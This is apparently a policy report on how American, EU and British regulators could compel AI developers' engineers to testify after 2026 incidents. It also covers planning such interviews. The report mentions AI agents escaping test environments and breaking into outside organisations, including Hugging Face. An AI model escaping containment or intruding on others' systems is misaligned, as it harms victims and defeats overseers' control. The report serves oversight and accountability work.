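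A developer would probably lose at this stage if it argued that the FTC has no authority over research safety. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts Co.* (2001), sellers of investment courses argued that other regulators had exclusive authority over them, but a federal appeals court enforced the FTC's demands. Unless an agency plainly has no jurisdiction, a company normally has to answer first and argue about jurisdiction if the agency later brings a case.

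The Constitution sets a firmer limit when officials investigate someone as punishment for speech. In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that advertisements on Musk's platform X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a broad CID about its work on advertising and its dealings with other groups. Media Matters sued, and that August a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the demand while the case continued. She found that retaliation was the likely motive, partly because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had made hostile public remarks before his appointment, as had people he later hired. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her order during the FTC's appeal. Both decisions were preliminary and left open whether the FTC had in fact retaliated.

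An AI company would have to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the demand would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was the reason for the demand. The third is usually the hardest to prove, and accusations of bias alone aren't enough. In 2023 X complained that an FTC inquiry into its handling of user data had become biased and asked a court to stop the agency from questioning Musk, but the judge refused.

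Anthropic has not publicly accused the FTC of retaliation, but it warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this, and noted that the testimony demands went out on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. Ferguson co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House body on AI, which earlier that month had criticised Anthropic over a "fraudulent" use of government systems. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protections that kept presidents from firing the heads of independent agencies at will, so the FTC is hardly insulated from the White House.

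The agency's stated reason is ordinary consumer protection. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. Anthropic had several such incidents. OpenAI received a document demand of similar length on the same day, and people at other companies received testimony demands. On the public evidence, a court would probably let the investigation go ahead. That could change if the documents showed that officials had chosen Anthropic because of its views, or if the undisclosed demands to other companies were much lighter.

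### Congress

Congressional committees can ask about dangerous research directly. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress may compel testimony on subjects about which it could legislate, which plainly include AI safety. A committee can't investigate merely to expose someone's private affairs or to put them on trial, but judges seldom question its purpose. The Constitution protects members and their aides from suits over their legislative work. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Court held that this protection barred an organisation's suit to block a subpoena for its bank records. An AI company that wants to challenge a subpoena therefore generally has to refuse to comply and defend itself afterwards.

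Committees question people in three main ways:

| Format | Must the witness attend? | Oath | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed interview | No | Usually none | Detailed questions from staff, often over a full day |
| Deposition | Yes, under subpoena | Yes | The same questions, put to a reluctant witness |
| Public hearing | Only under subpoena | Often | Putting an executive on the record before the public |

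Committees do most of their detailed work in transcribed interviews and depositions. In a House hearing, each member normally gets five minutes, and an executive can use up most of that with one long answer. In an interview, a committee lawyer can spend an hour on one decision. Although a transcribed interview is voluntary and usually unsworn, knowingly lying in a properly authorised committee investigation is still a federal crime. House deposition rules have generally allowed the witness's personal lawyer but excluded lawyers for other parties, which makes it harder for an employer to listen in.

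Congress used two of these formats to question the chip industry in December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, arrived on 1 December for a closed-door interview with members of two House committees. They were looking into whether restricted chips had reached China through one of Nvidia's customers. Public hearings in both chambers followed that week. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on an earlier claim to have counted every chip shipped to that customer, and afterwards accused him of lying to Congress. It adds that subpoenas for Nvidia's directors looked likely. The dispute over Huang's claim concerned one phrase in a press interview, and a committee could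 find much more to question in an AI developer's published safety reports.

When a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to vote for contempt. Criminal contempt carries one to twelve months in prison, and the Trump adviser Steve Bannon served four months after refusing to testify about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. From January 2027, Democratic-led chambers may be asking a Republican administration to prosecute executives it has signed an accord with.

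Alternatively, a statute lets the Senate bring a civil suit against private individuals. In 2016 senators voted 96 to 0 to enforce a subpoena against Carl Ferrer, who ran the classified-advertising site Backpage and had withheld documents about how it screened sex advertisements. A judge ordered him to comply that August, about ten months after the subpoena was issued. The House has no such statute, although courts have heard suits that it authorised case by case. Either chamber could in theory arrest a witness itself, but neither has done so since 1935.

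Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. On election night, Senator Ed Markey joked that someone would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Tech Policy Press, which published the roundup, is keeping a list of the investigations that incoming committee leaders have promised. Their subjects include AI companies, chips, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House.

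Who will run an AI investigation is still unclear. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint AI committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. The choice affects who testifies, because a single committee with a technical staff could interview thirty engineers over six months and compare their accounts, while five committees that each want a hearing are more likely to call the same three chief executives.

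### State attorneys general

State consumer-protection laws resemble the FTC Act, and many let the attorney general question people under oath before filing a lawsuit. New York's attorney general can subpoena witnesses when investigating persistent fraud or illegality in business. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, can subpoena witnesses and ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. California judges review these subpoenas under much the same test as in *Morton Salt*.

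According to Curi, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the FTC's document demands, alleging that it misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. Once such a suit survives OpenAI's early objections, the states' lawyers can take depositions and ask about internal safety reviews that bear on what OpenAI told the public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Act creates no new interview power, but it gives the attorney general a clear reason to use the general subpoena power to ask an engineer whether the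 company skipped a test that its plan required. The FTC would have to connect the same question to consumers.

The obstacles are mostly practical. Few states can match the technical staff of a frontier developer, and a state's subpoena doesn't automatically bind a witness who lives elsewhere, so investigators may need help from a court in the witness's state. Courts can also block retaliatory demands. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking Texas's attorney general from enforcing a demand to Media Matters over its reporting about X. States can share the work, as they did when suing OpenAI. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, including Texas and Ohio. They expect the states to move faster than Congress.

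### The SEC and the Defense Production Act

SEC staff can compel sworn testimony once they have a formal order, and this power becomes more relevant to AI as developers sell shares to the public. A listed company must describe its main risks, and it can mislead investors about a safety incident as well as about revenue. A private company may not deceive buyers of its shares either. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors around the time of Altman's firing.

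SEC investigators can question anyone who may know whether a statement was accurate, including the engineers who ran the tests. In 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, whose product Russian hackers had compromised, and its head of security. It argued that staff had privately described weaknesses that the company's public security statement concealed. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 but let the one about the security statement continue, and the SEC dropped the case in November 2025. An AI developer's safety framework could attract a similar claim, but the SEC would need to show that the misleading part mattered to investors. A frightening research result might not matter to them if it had little effect on the company's prospects.

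The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, contains a broader power. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and that the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to make AI companies report on training and safety tests. The section also mentions sworn testimony, but the Commerce Department has used it mostly to survey industries. Congress had renewed the Act only until September 2025, though section 705 by its own terms continues for two years after the Act lapses. Using section 705 to question researchers would be legally untested, and a court might ask how the questions related to administering a law about defence production.

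The White House has also been issuing instructions to AI companies. Curi reports that the Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies have strong reasons to obey, because the White House can make things difficult for them. But these instructions, like the September accord, don't require individual engineers to answer an auditor's questions.

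### The bills before Congress

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal agencies can issue subpoenas and similar demands only where a law authorises them. A new AI regulator would therefore have no power to compel testimony if the bill creating it didn't mention the subject.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would look inside developers | Questioning of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
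| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Licensed private auditors | Auditors reportedly get access to personnel |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House, sent to two committees | Independent verification organisations | No subpoena power for the regulator |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan's new version, without its former Republican co-leader | Independent verification organisations | None in published summaries |
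| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations, under a licensing system | None in published summaries |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators based at the companies | Daily contact with staff, but no duty to answer in published summaries |

The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* relies on private auditors, whom the government would license to check whether developers comply with the Act and whether their safety plans are adequate. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for software buyers, says these auditors would have full access to records, personnel and systems. Access to personnel falls short of a duty on each person to answer, and the guide doesn't mention an oath. The government's own inquiries would be more limited,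 with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessing AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and the auditors' reports.

In July, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte turned the core of that draft into the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. The July bill would have made developers report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it gave the regulator no power to demand documents or question anyone, so if a model escaped a test, officials would have had to rely on the company's voluntary cooperation to learn how it happened.

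According to Hashim and colleagues, all three current proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's powers would survive. Their article doesn't mention a power to question staff, under oath or otherwise, in any of the three.

The MONITOR Act could still give its regulator considerable leverage, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. An official who didn't get a candid answer could withhold approval, as bank supervisors can with a merger. This would put pressure on the company, but not on a former employee, or on a current one whose honest answer would hurt its application. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have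 less of this leverage.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in placing officials close to knowledgeable AI company staff. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. To check compliance with such limits, it would have to rely heavily on what researchers say about their own work, since outsiders can't easily measure how much of that work the AI is doing. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

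The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, investigated digital incidents without any power to compel testimony, relying instead on voluntary interviews and documents. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the Board found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the theft of a crucial security key, later realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and left it uncorrected for months. Microsoft corrected it only after the Board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Voluntary questioning can evidently work well when a company depends on the government's goodwill. But the Board was not established by statute, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

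A power to take testimony would add perhaps a page to any of these bills. Sponsors could borrow tested language for sworn hearings from Section 20 of the FTC Act, and the right to "question privately" during routine visits from the workplace-safety law. They could add both when they reintroduce their bills, since any that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

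## What European and British law allows

The European Union already has the kind of regulator those American bills would create, with powers made for advanced AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from developers, examine their models, order changes and impose fines. But it can't summon an engineer to explain how a model escaped a test. Several British bodies can compel interviews, though most can do so only on a particular subject, such as personal data or online content.

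### The Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both AI systems, such as chatbots and recruitment tools, and the general-purpose models underneath them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's rules for models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks.

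The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, using four articles of the Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand a model's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | The company or its lawyers write the answer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | Only if the information received was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
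| 93 | Request compliance or risk-reduction measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Risk-reduction measures require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The company remains responsible for what its lawyers write, and the Commission can fine it for a reply that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". The Commission could therefore fine a company for a true but misleading answer like the one in *Bronston*, which is not perjury in the United States.

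The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it demands information or access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes this as a way to gather more information before asking for access, and officials can use it to ask about internal tests and safeguards. It is the closest thing to an interview in the rules for models, but the company can choose whom to send. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists the grounds for fines under Article 101, and they don't expressly include making a misleading remark in a dialogue.

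### Employee-level access

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations of AI models work. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. They may be given "all levels of access granted to employees", and the company may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

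The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. The evaluators could then rerun an incident from partway through, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos 5, and change details without the company learning which ones.

However, the phrase about employees describes access to a model. An employee can also go to meetings, read internal messages and ask a colleague why a test failed, none of which the regulation mentions. Charnock and colleagues wanted embedded evaluators to gather information through infrastructure, staff and documents. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and access to much of the infrastructure under Article 92, but neither article lets it demand time with staff.

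The rest of the regulation is just as focused on written material. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages. In EU competition cases a company can ask for an oral hearing at that point, but the European Commission did not provide for one here. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

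The Commission might try to read a power to interview staff into Article 91 of the Act, which covers "any additional information", since a spoken answer is information. But the duty to supply it falls on the company. If officials asked OpenAI to state what each person who handled the alarm of 5 July had known, they would receive the company's account, reviewed by its lawyers.

Article 53(3) of the Act also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission. The Future of Life Institute thinks this duty probably goes beyond obeying specific requests, and that the Commission could fine a company for breaching it. The duty might help against a developer that ordered its staff not to talk, but it is a poor basis for summoning individuals, because EU legislators have spelled out interview powers when they wanted them, most recently for online platforms, two years before they passed the AI Act.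 Officials can still ask engineers for voluntary interviews.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new Article 75a lets AI Office officials ask staff for "oral or written explanations" about relevant facts and documents during an inspection, and record the answers.

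This power belongs to the rules for AI systems and covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and the Claude app appear to qualify. But the Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over models in Articles 91 to 93 and 101, so an inspector checking a chatbot can't simply switch to checking the duties that apply to the model.

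The duties on systems are also fairly narrow for now, because the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An inspector could ask how a company stops its image generator from making sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the Act has banned since 2 December. The inspector would find it much harder to justify asking why an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

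Officials can enter only premises in the EU. If an employee gives wrong or incomplete answers during a formally ordered inspection, the AI Office can make the company pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until the answers are corrected. The Omnibus sets no penalty for the employee, and it doesn't provide for putting staff under oath or summoning them for questioning on another day.

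The Omnibus also forbids the AI Office to use the general powers of product-safety authorities to get around these limits. Officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act regulates both models and systems, so an answer given during a chatbot inspection might be usable in a case about the model. A developer would surely object, and no court has ruled on the question.

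### Interviews in competition and platform cases

The Commission has much more experience questioning people in competition cases. Article 19 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs those cases, lets it interview anyone who consents. Article 68 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is almost identical. Neither article lets the Commission compel anyone to give an interview, and in competition cases it can't fine a person for misleading it in a voluntary one.

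During a competition inspection, European Commission officials can ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. The Commission can fine the company up to 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer. If the employee had no authority to speak for the company, the company gets a chance to correct the answer. This is fair to the company, but it also lets its lawyers water down a candid answer. Officials should keep the original recording and compare it with the correction.

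A 2019 directive requires every EU country to let its national competition authority summon people for interviews if they may have relevant information. EU legislators have therefore accepted compelled interviews in principle, but they have not given the Commission the power to compel them.

In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must record every interview it conducts to collect information about an investigation, even if the meeting is called informal. The Commission had fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for using rebates to shut out its rival AMD. During the investigation, in 2006, its officials spent more than five hours with a senior executive of Dell, one of Intel's customers, but wrote only an internal note that listed the topics without what the executive had said about them. The court didn't overturn the Commission's decision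 over the missing record, because Intel hadn't shown that a proper one would have helped its defence.

In 2022 a lower EU court annulled a €997 million fine against Qualcomm, another chipmaker, partly because the Commission had kept inadequate records of meetings and calls with other companies.

The duty to record interviews comes from the competition rules, and the AI Act has no equivalent for voluntary conversations. A court might still require something similar to protect a developer's right to defend itself. The AI Office would be wise to record these conversations rather than risk having a court overturn a large fine.

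### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission was already discussing the agent incidents with both companies on 1 August, the day before its powers began. Both handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

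On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

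The panel was holding a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. A majority of its members can issue a formal alert about a model, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Commission can also appoint members as evaluators without an open call. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI and would have a good idea of what to ask there. The AI Office may need the help, since only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

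On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission had wanted to know whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would start the formal route to a fine but would not give officials any new power to question staff.

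### The dispute over research

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply to what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and the main model in OpenAI's case was an unreleased prototype.

The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the agents' break-ins at real organisations may not count as such testing. The Act defines it as a trial of a system outside a laboratory or simulation in order to gather data, and neither company had planned to try its agents on outsiders.

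Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) analyses the exemptions in detail and warns researchers against assuming that their work falls outside the Act.

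The Commission's case is probably strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, or that the company later released there. It is weakest for a prototype that the company never released. If the courts accept the companies' view, the EU's regulator will be able to inspect a finished model in great detail but do little about an accident during its development.

A second exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. To apply it, officials have to know what a model was for. The people who worked on a model may remember discussing which product it would go into, even if it was listed as research in the project plan.

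### What written questions can settle

The AI Office can settle much of this in writing, but some points depend on what a particular person understood at the time:

| Topic | What a written reply can settle | What would need a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Which tests had internet access, on what dates and with whose approval | Whether the approver realised that the environment was open |
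| External evaluation | Which outsiders tested each model, and with what access | Whether anyone steered them away from a worrying result |
| Monitoring | How many agents ran without monitoring, and which alerts went off | What the person who saw an alert made of it |
| Victims in the EU | Which organisations the agents reached, and when the company told them | Why the company waited, if it did |
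| Purpose of the model | What the project documents called it | Whether the team expected to turn it into a product |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they become aware of their model's involvement. A written reply can give the date a company says it became aware. But for Anthropic's January intrusion, which the company found in August, the deadline would depend on whether anyone there had understood the records earlier.

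The Commission must also show intent or negligence before imposing a fine. It can often prove negligence from documents, since a company that left a test connected to the internet will struggle to argue that it took enough care. Intent is much harder to prove without questioning people, because the Commission has to show that someone knew about the connection and carried on.

The AI Office can't compel an interview, but it could ask each company who made the key decisions and then invite those people to talk. If a company refused to let any of them accept, officials would at least know where to direct the next written request.

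### Britain

Britain has no regulator for frontier models, but several of its public bodies can make a developer's staff answer questions:

| Body | Power to question staff | What the questions must concern |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | Interview notices, under a 2025 law | Suspected breaches of data protection law |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Compulsory interviews during an investigation | Duties under the Online Safety Act, such as dealing with illegal content |
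| Competition and Markets Authority | Compulsory interviews during an investigation | Suspected breaches of competition law |
| Health and Safety Executive | Section 20 interviews | Risks to health and safety from work |
| Statutory public inquiry | Summonses, and evidence under oath | Whatever its terms of reference cover |
| Parliamentary committee | Summonses, and evidence under oath if it chooses | Subjects within its remit |
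| AI Security Institute | None | Whatever the developer agrees to discuss |

The regulators could investigate model safety only indirectly. If an AI agent broke into a British company and copied its customers' records, the data protection regulator might ask the developer's engineers how the agent got out, to help establish whether the developer had protected personal data. It would have no reason to ask about a dangerous model that had exposed nobody's data. The Health and Safety Executive might argue that a dangerous model puts the public at risk, but using section 20 in this way would be new.

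A statutory inquiry could ask about all of it. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister can set one up when events have caused, or might cause, public concern, and refusing to answer its summons without a reasonable excuse is a crime. A close parallel is the inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office accounting software whose faults contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran local branches. The inquiry began in 2020 without legal powers, which the government gave it in 2021. In 2024 its lawyers spent four days questioning Gareth Jenkins, a former engineer at Fujitsu, which supplied the software. By then more than twenty years had passed since some of the events, so a statutory inquiry is not a tool for a fast-moving AI incident.

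The AI Security Institute has the best technical access of any British body, but only because developers agree to it. It tests models before and after release and discusses its findings with the developers' engineers. A developer could end the arrangement without breaking the law, and the state would not penalise an engineer who ignored the Institute's questions. The voluntary arrangement lets the Institute see unreleased models that a regulator might not know existed, and it gives engineers less reason to bring a lawyer. One of the 2026 incidents took place in the Institute's own tests, so its staff might be witnesses in any British inquiry.

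### Witnesses in the United States

Most of the people who ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests probably live in California, where a European or British summons has no direct force. The AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU to keep documents and deal with officials, but the representative may know nothing about a test in San Francisco. British bodies are better placed to question Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

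Parliament has faced this problem before. In 2018 a House of Commons committee repeatedly invited Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to testify about the misuse of personal data, and he declined. That November the committee learned that Ted Kramer, whose software company was suing Facebook, was in London on business and had internal Facebook documents with him. Parliamentary officials escorted him to the House of Commons, where he handed over the documents, even though a Californian court had sealed them. The committee was lucky that Kramer was in London, and a well-advised AI executive would stay out of the country.

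Under section 1782 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a U.S. federal judge may order someone in the judge's district to testify or produce documents for use before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), which arose from the same dispute over Intel's rebates, the Supreme Court held that the European Commission can count as a tribunal when it decides competition cases. The same reasoning could apply when the Commission decides whether to fine AI companies.

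But the Supreme Court left the decision to the judge, who can refuse a request that looks like a way around the limits of foreign law. A developer would make that objection to a request from the Commission, which can't compel the same testimony under EU law. The Commission would also have to reverse its earlier position, since it told the Supreme Court that it was not a tribunal and didn't want the help. The lower court then denied AMD's request.

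A European or British regulator could ask the FTC for help instead. A 2006 law lets the FTC use its investigative powers for a foreign agency if the suspected conduct resembles something that American consumer law forbids. A misleading safety claim might qualify, but a poor risk assessment probably wouldn't. Politics is another obstacle. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, warned American technology companies that they might break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored them to satisfy European or British rules.

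In practice, the Commission's best option is to persuade the company to cooperate. A developer that wants to keep selling in Europe has a strong reason to let its engineers join a video call, especially while officials are deciding whether to open a case. The AI Act also lets the Commission accept a company's commitments to reduce systemic risk and make them binding. The Commission could ask for a commitment to give outside evaluators regular access to staff, if it can show that this would reduce the risk. The company would then have to allow the interviews, but each engineer could still refuse to answer.

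## Planning and holding the interviews

An engineer who is willing or legally required to talk may still reveal little if investigators have picked the wrong person or ask poor questions. Investigators do most of the work before the interview.

Suppose a developer publishes a safety report on 3 June for a new model, K. The report gives K a score of 48% on a 200-question test of how well it helps people fix failed virology experiments. The company had promised extra safeguards at 60%. In September a regulator obtains the full list of test runs and finds one from 14 April that the report leaves out. For that run, researchers had switched off the model's refusals and given it several attempts at each question, and K scored 71%.

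### From the question to the witness list

Investigators would do better to start by asking who knew about the April run before 3 June, who decided to leave it out, and what their reasons were at the time. Asking "Why did the company hide a dangerous result?" assumes that someone hid it, when the researchers may have thought the software had graded the answers wrongly, or the report's editor may never have seen the run. Investigators could also ask how the company decides which results to publish. This might uncover a habit instead of a single lapse, but the inquiry would take longer and the company's lawyers would have more to contest. A small team should probably start with the narrow questions and widen the inquiry if it finds a second omission.

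The regulator should order the company to preserve records the same day, before anyone drafts a detailed document request. Davis Polk's *SEC updates its enforcement manual* suggests that the SEC's 2026 manual may lead to more such preservation requests, some covering broad topics, and that companies may try to negotiate narrower ones. An AI developer would have fair grounds to do so, since storing every agent transcript is expensive. In this case the regulator should still insist on the saved copy of K from April, the test's settings and graded answers, every draft of the report with its comments, and any chat channel that auto-deletes messages.

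Investigators then have to decide how much to read before they interview anyone. Reading everything could take a year, but for model K, seven weeks of messages and drafts from a handful of people would be enough to start with.

Investigators can use these records to list the facts that matter, such as the score, any doubts about the grading and the deletion of a paragraph from the draft, and write beside each one who could have known it. Access records for the results page will supply many of the names, and the company can supply others. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC's Division of Enforcement Updates Its Enforcement Manual*, companies can earn credit from the SEC by identifying key witnesses and facilitating voluntary interviews. Such help saves time, but a company may prefer to offer people whose answers it can predict, so investigators should draw up their own list first. Davis Polk notes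 that SEC staff often have witnesses fill in a background questionnaire before they testify. An AI regulator could use one to ask which projects each person worked on and which tools and chat channels they used.

The witnesses should come from several ranks and teams. For model K they would include the researcher who ran the test, the colleague who checked the grading, their team leader, the report's editor and the executive who approved it. One or two people from outside that chain, such as the engineer who set up the model for the run, are also worth interviewing, because they have less reason to defend the decision and may have heard how others talked about it.

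### How many interviews it takes

In routine interviews, nobody knows beforehand which fact is missing, so investigators can't draw up such a list. A formula gives a rough estimate of their chance of learning the fact. If a share *q* of staff know it and each would disclose it with probability *d*, a randomly chosen person reveals it with probability *qd*. All *n* independent interviews fail with probability (1 − *qd*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. The inputs below are invented, and real values for an AI developer could be very different.

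| Who gives the 12 interviews | *q* | *d* | Chance that someone reveals the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chosen at random | 0.1 | 0.3 | 31% |
| Staff chosen at random, more candid | 0.1 | 0.6 | 52% |
| A well-chosen group | 0.5 | 0.3 | 86% |
| A well-chosen group, more candid | 0.5 | 0.6 | 99% |
| The same group, with a 30% chance that all withhold together | 0.5 | 0.6 | 69% |

With these numbers, choosing the right group to interview helps more than doubling everyone's candour. Even if staff were twice as candid, investigators who chose interviewees at random would need about 70 interviews to match the 99%.

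The last row covers the case where people don't decide independently. A manager may have asked the whole team to keep quiet, or the team members may all have concluded that the result was meaningless. The investigators' chance of success then can't rise above 70%, however many members of the team they question. To do better, they need logs or a witness from outside the team, such as a contractor or a former employee.

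### Notice and the order of witnesses

With a week's notice, a witness can find a lawyer and reread old messages to be ready for questions. Colleagues can also use the week to agree on a story. A reasonable compromise is to tell witnesses the topic and the dates but not which documents the investigators will show them. An unannounced interview makes more sense if investigators expect someone to destroy records, although copying the records early removes much of that risk.

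Curi reported that the FTC wanted testimony from Anthropic executives, so it seems to have started near the top. Questioning senior people first commits them to an account before they learn what their staff have said. But an executive who never saw the details can answer truthfully in generalities, and investigators who haven't spoken to the engineers won't know what to challenge. Starting with junior staff gives investigators those details, but a lawyer who represents both the employee and the company may tell executives what was asked.

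For model K, the researcher who ran the test should probably go first and the executive last, with everyone in between questioned over a day or two to give them little time to compare notes. If the drafts suggest that the executive ordered the deletion, a short early interview with that person is worthwhile even if it means a second one later. Junior witnesses who fear blame may want immunity before they talk, which can delay the interviews. At the SEC, a new committee must approve requests for immunity and cooperation agreements, according to Whiteford.

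### Helping people remember

*Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* sets out the stages of a witness interview based on current practice in Britain and elsewhere. The interviewer explains the purpose, gives instructions that help the witness remember, lets them tell the whole story uninterrupted, asks follow-up questions and then closes the interview. In its guidance for American police, the research institute RTI also recommends explaining the ground rules and asking mostly open questions.

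Much of this comes from the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the original setting, to report everything, even fragments, and to go through the events in more than one order. The interviewer might say to the colleague who checked K's grading, "Think back to the afternoon when the scores came in. Where were you, and what was on your screen? Tell me everything you remember, even if it seems trivial."

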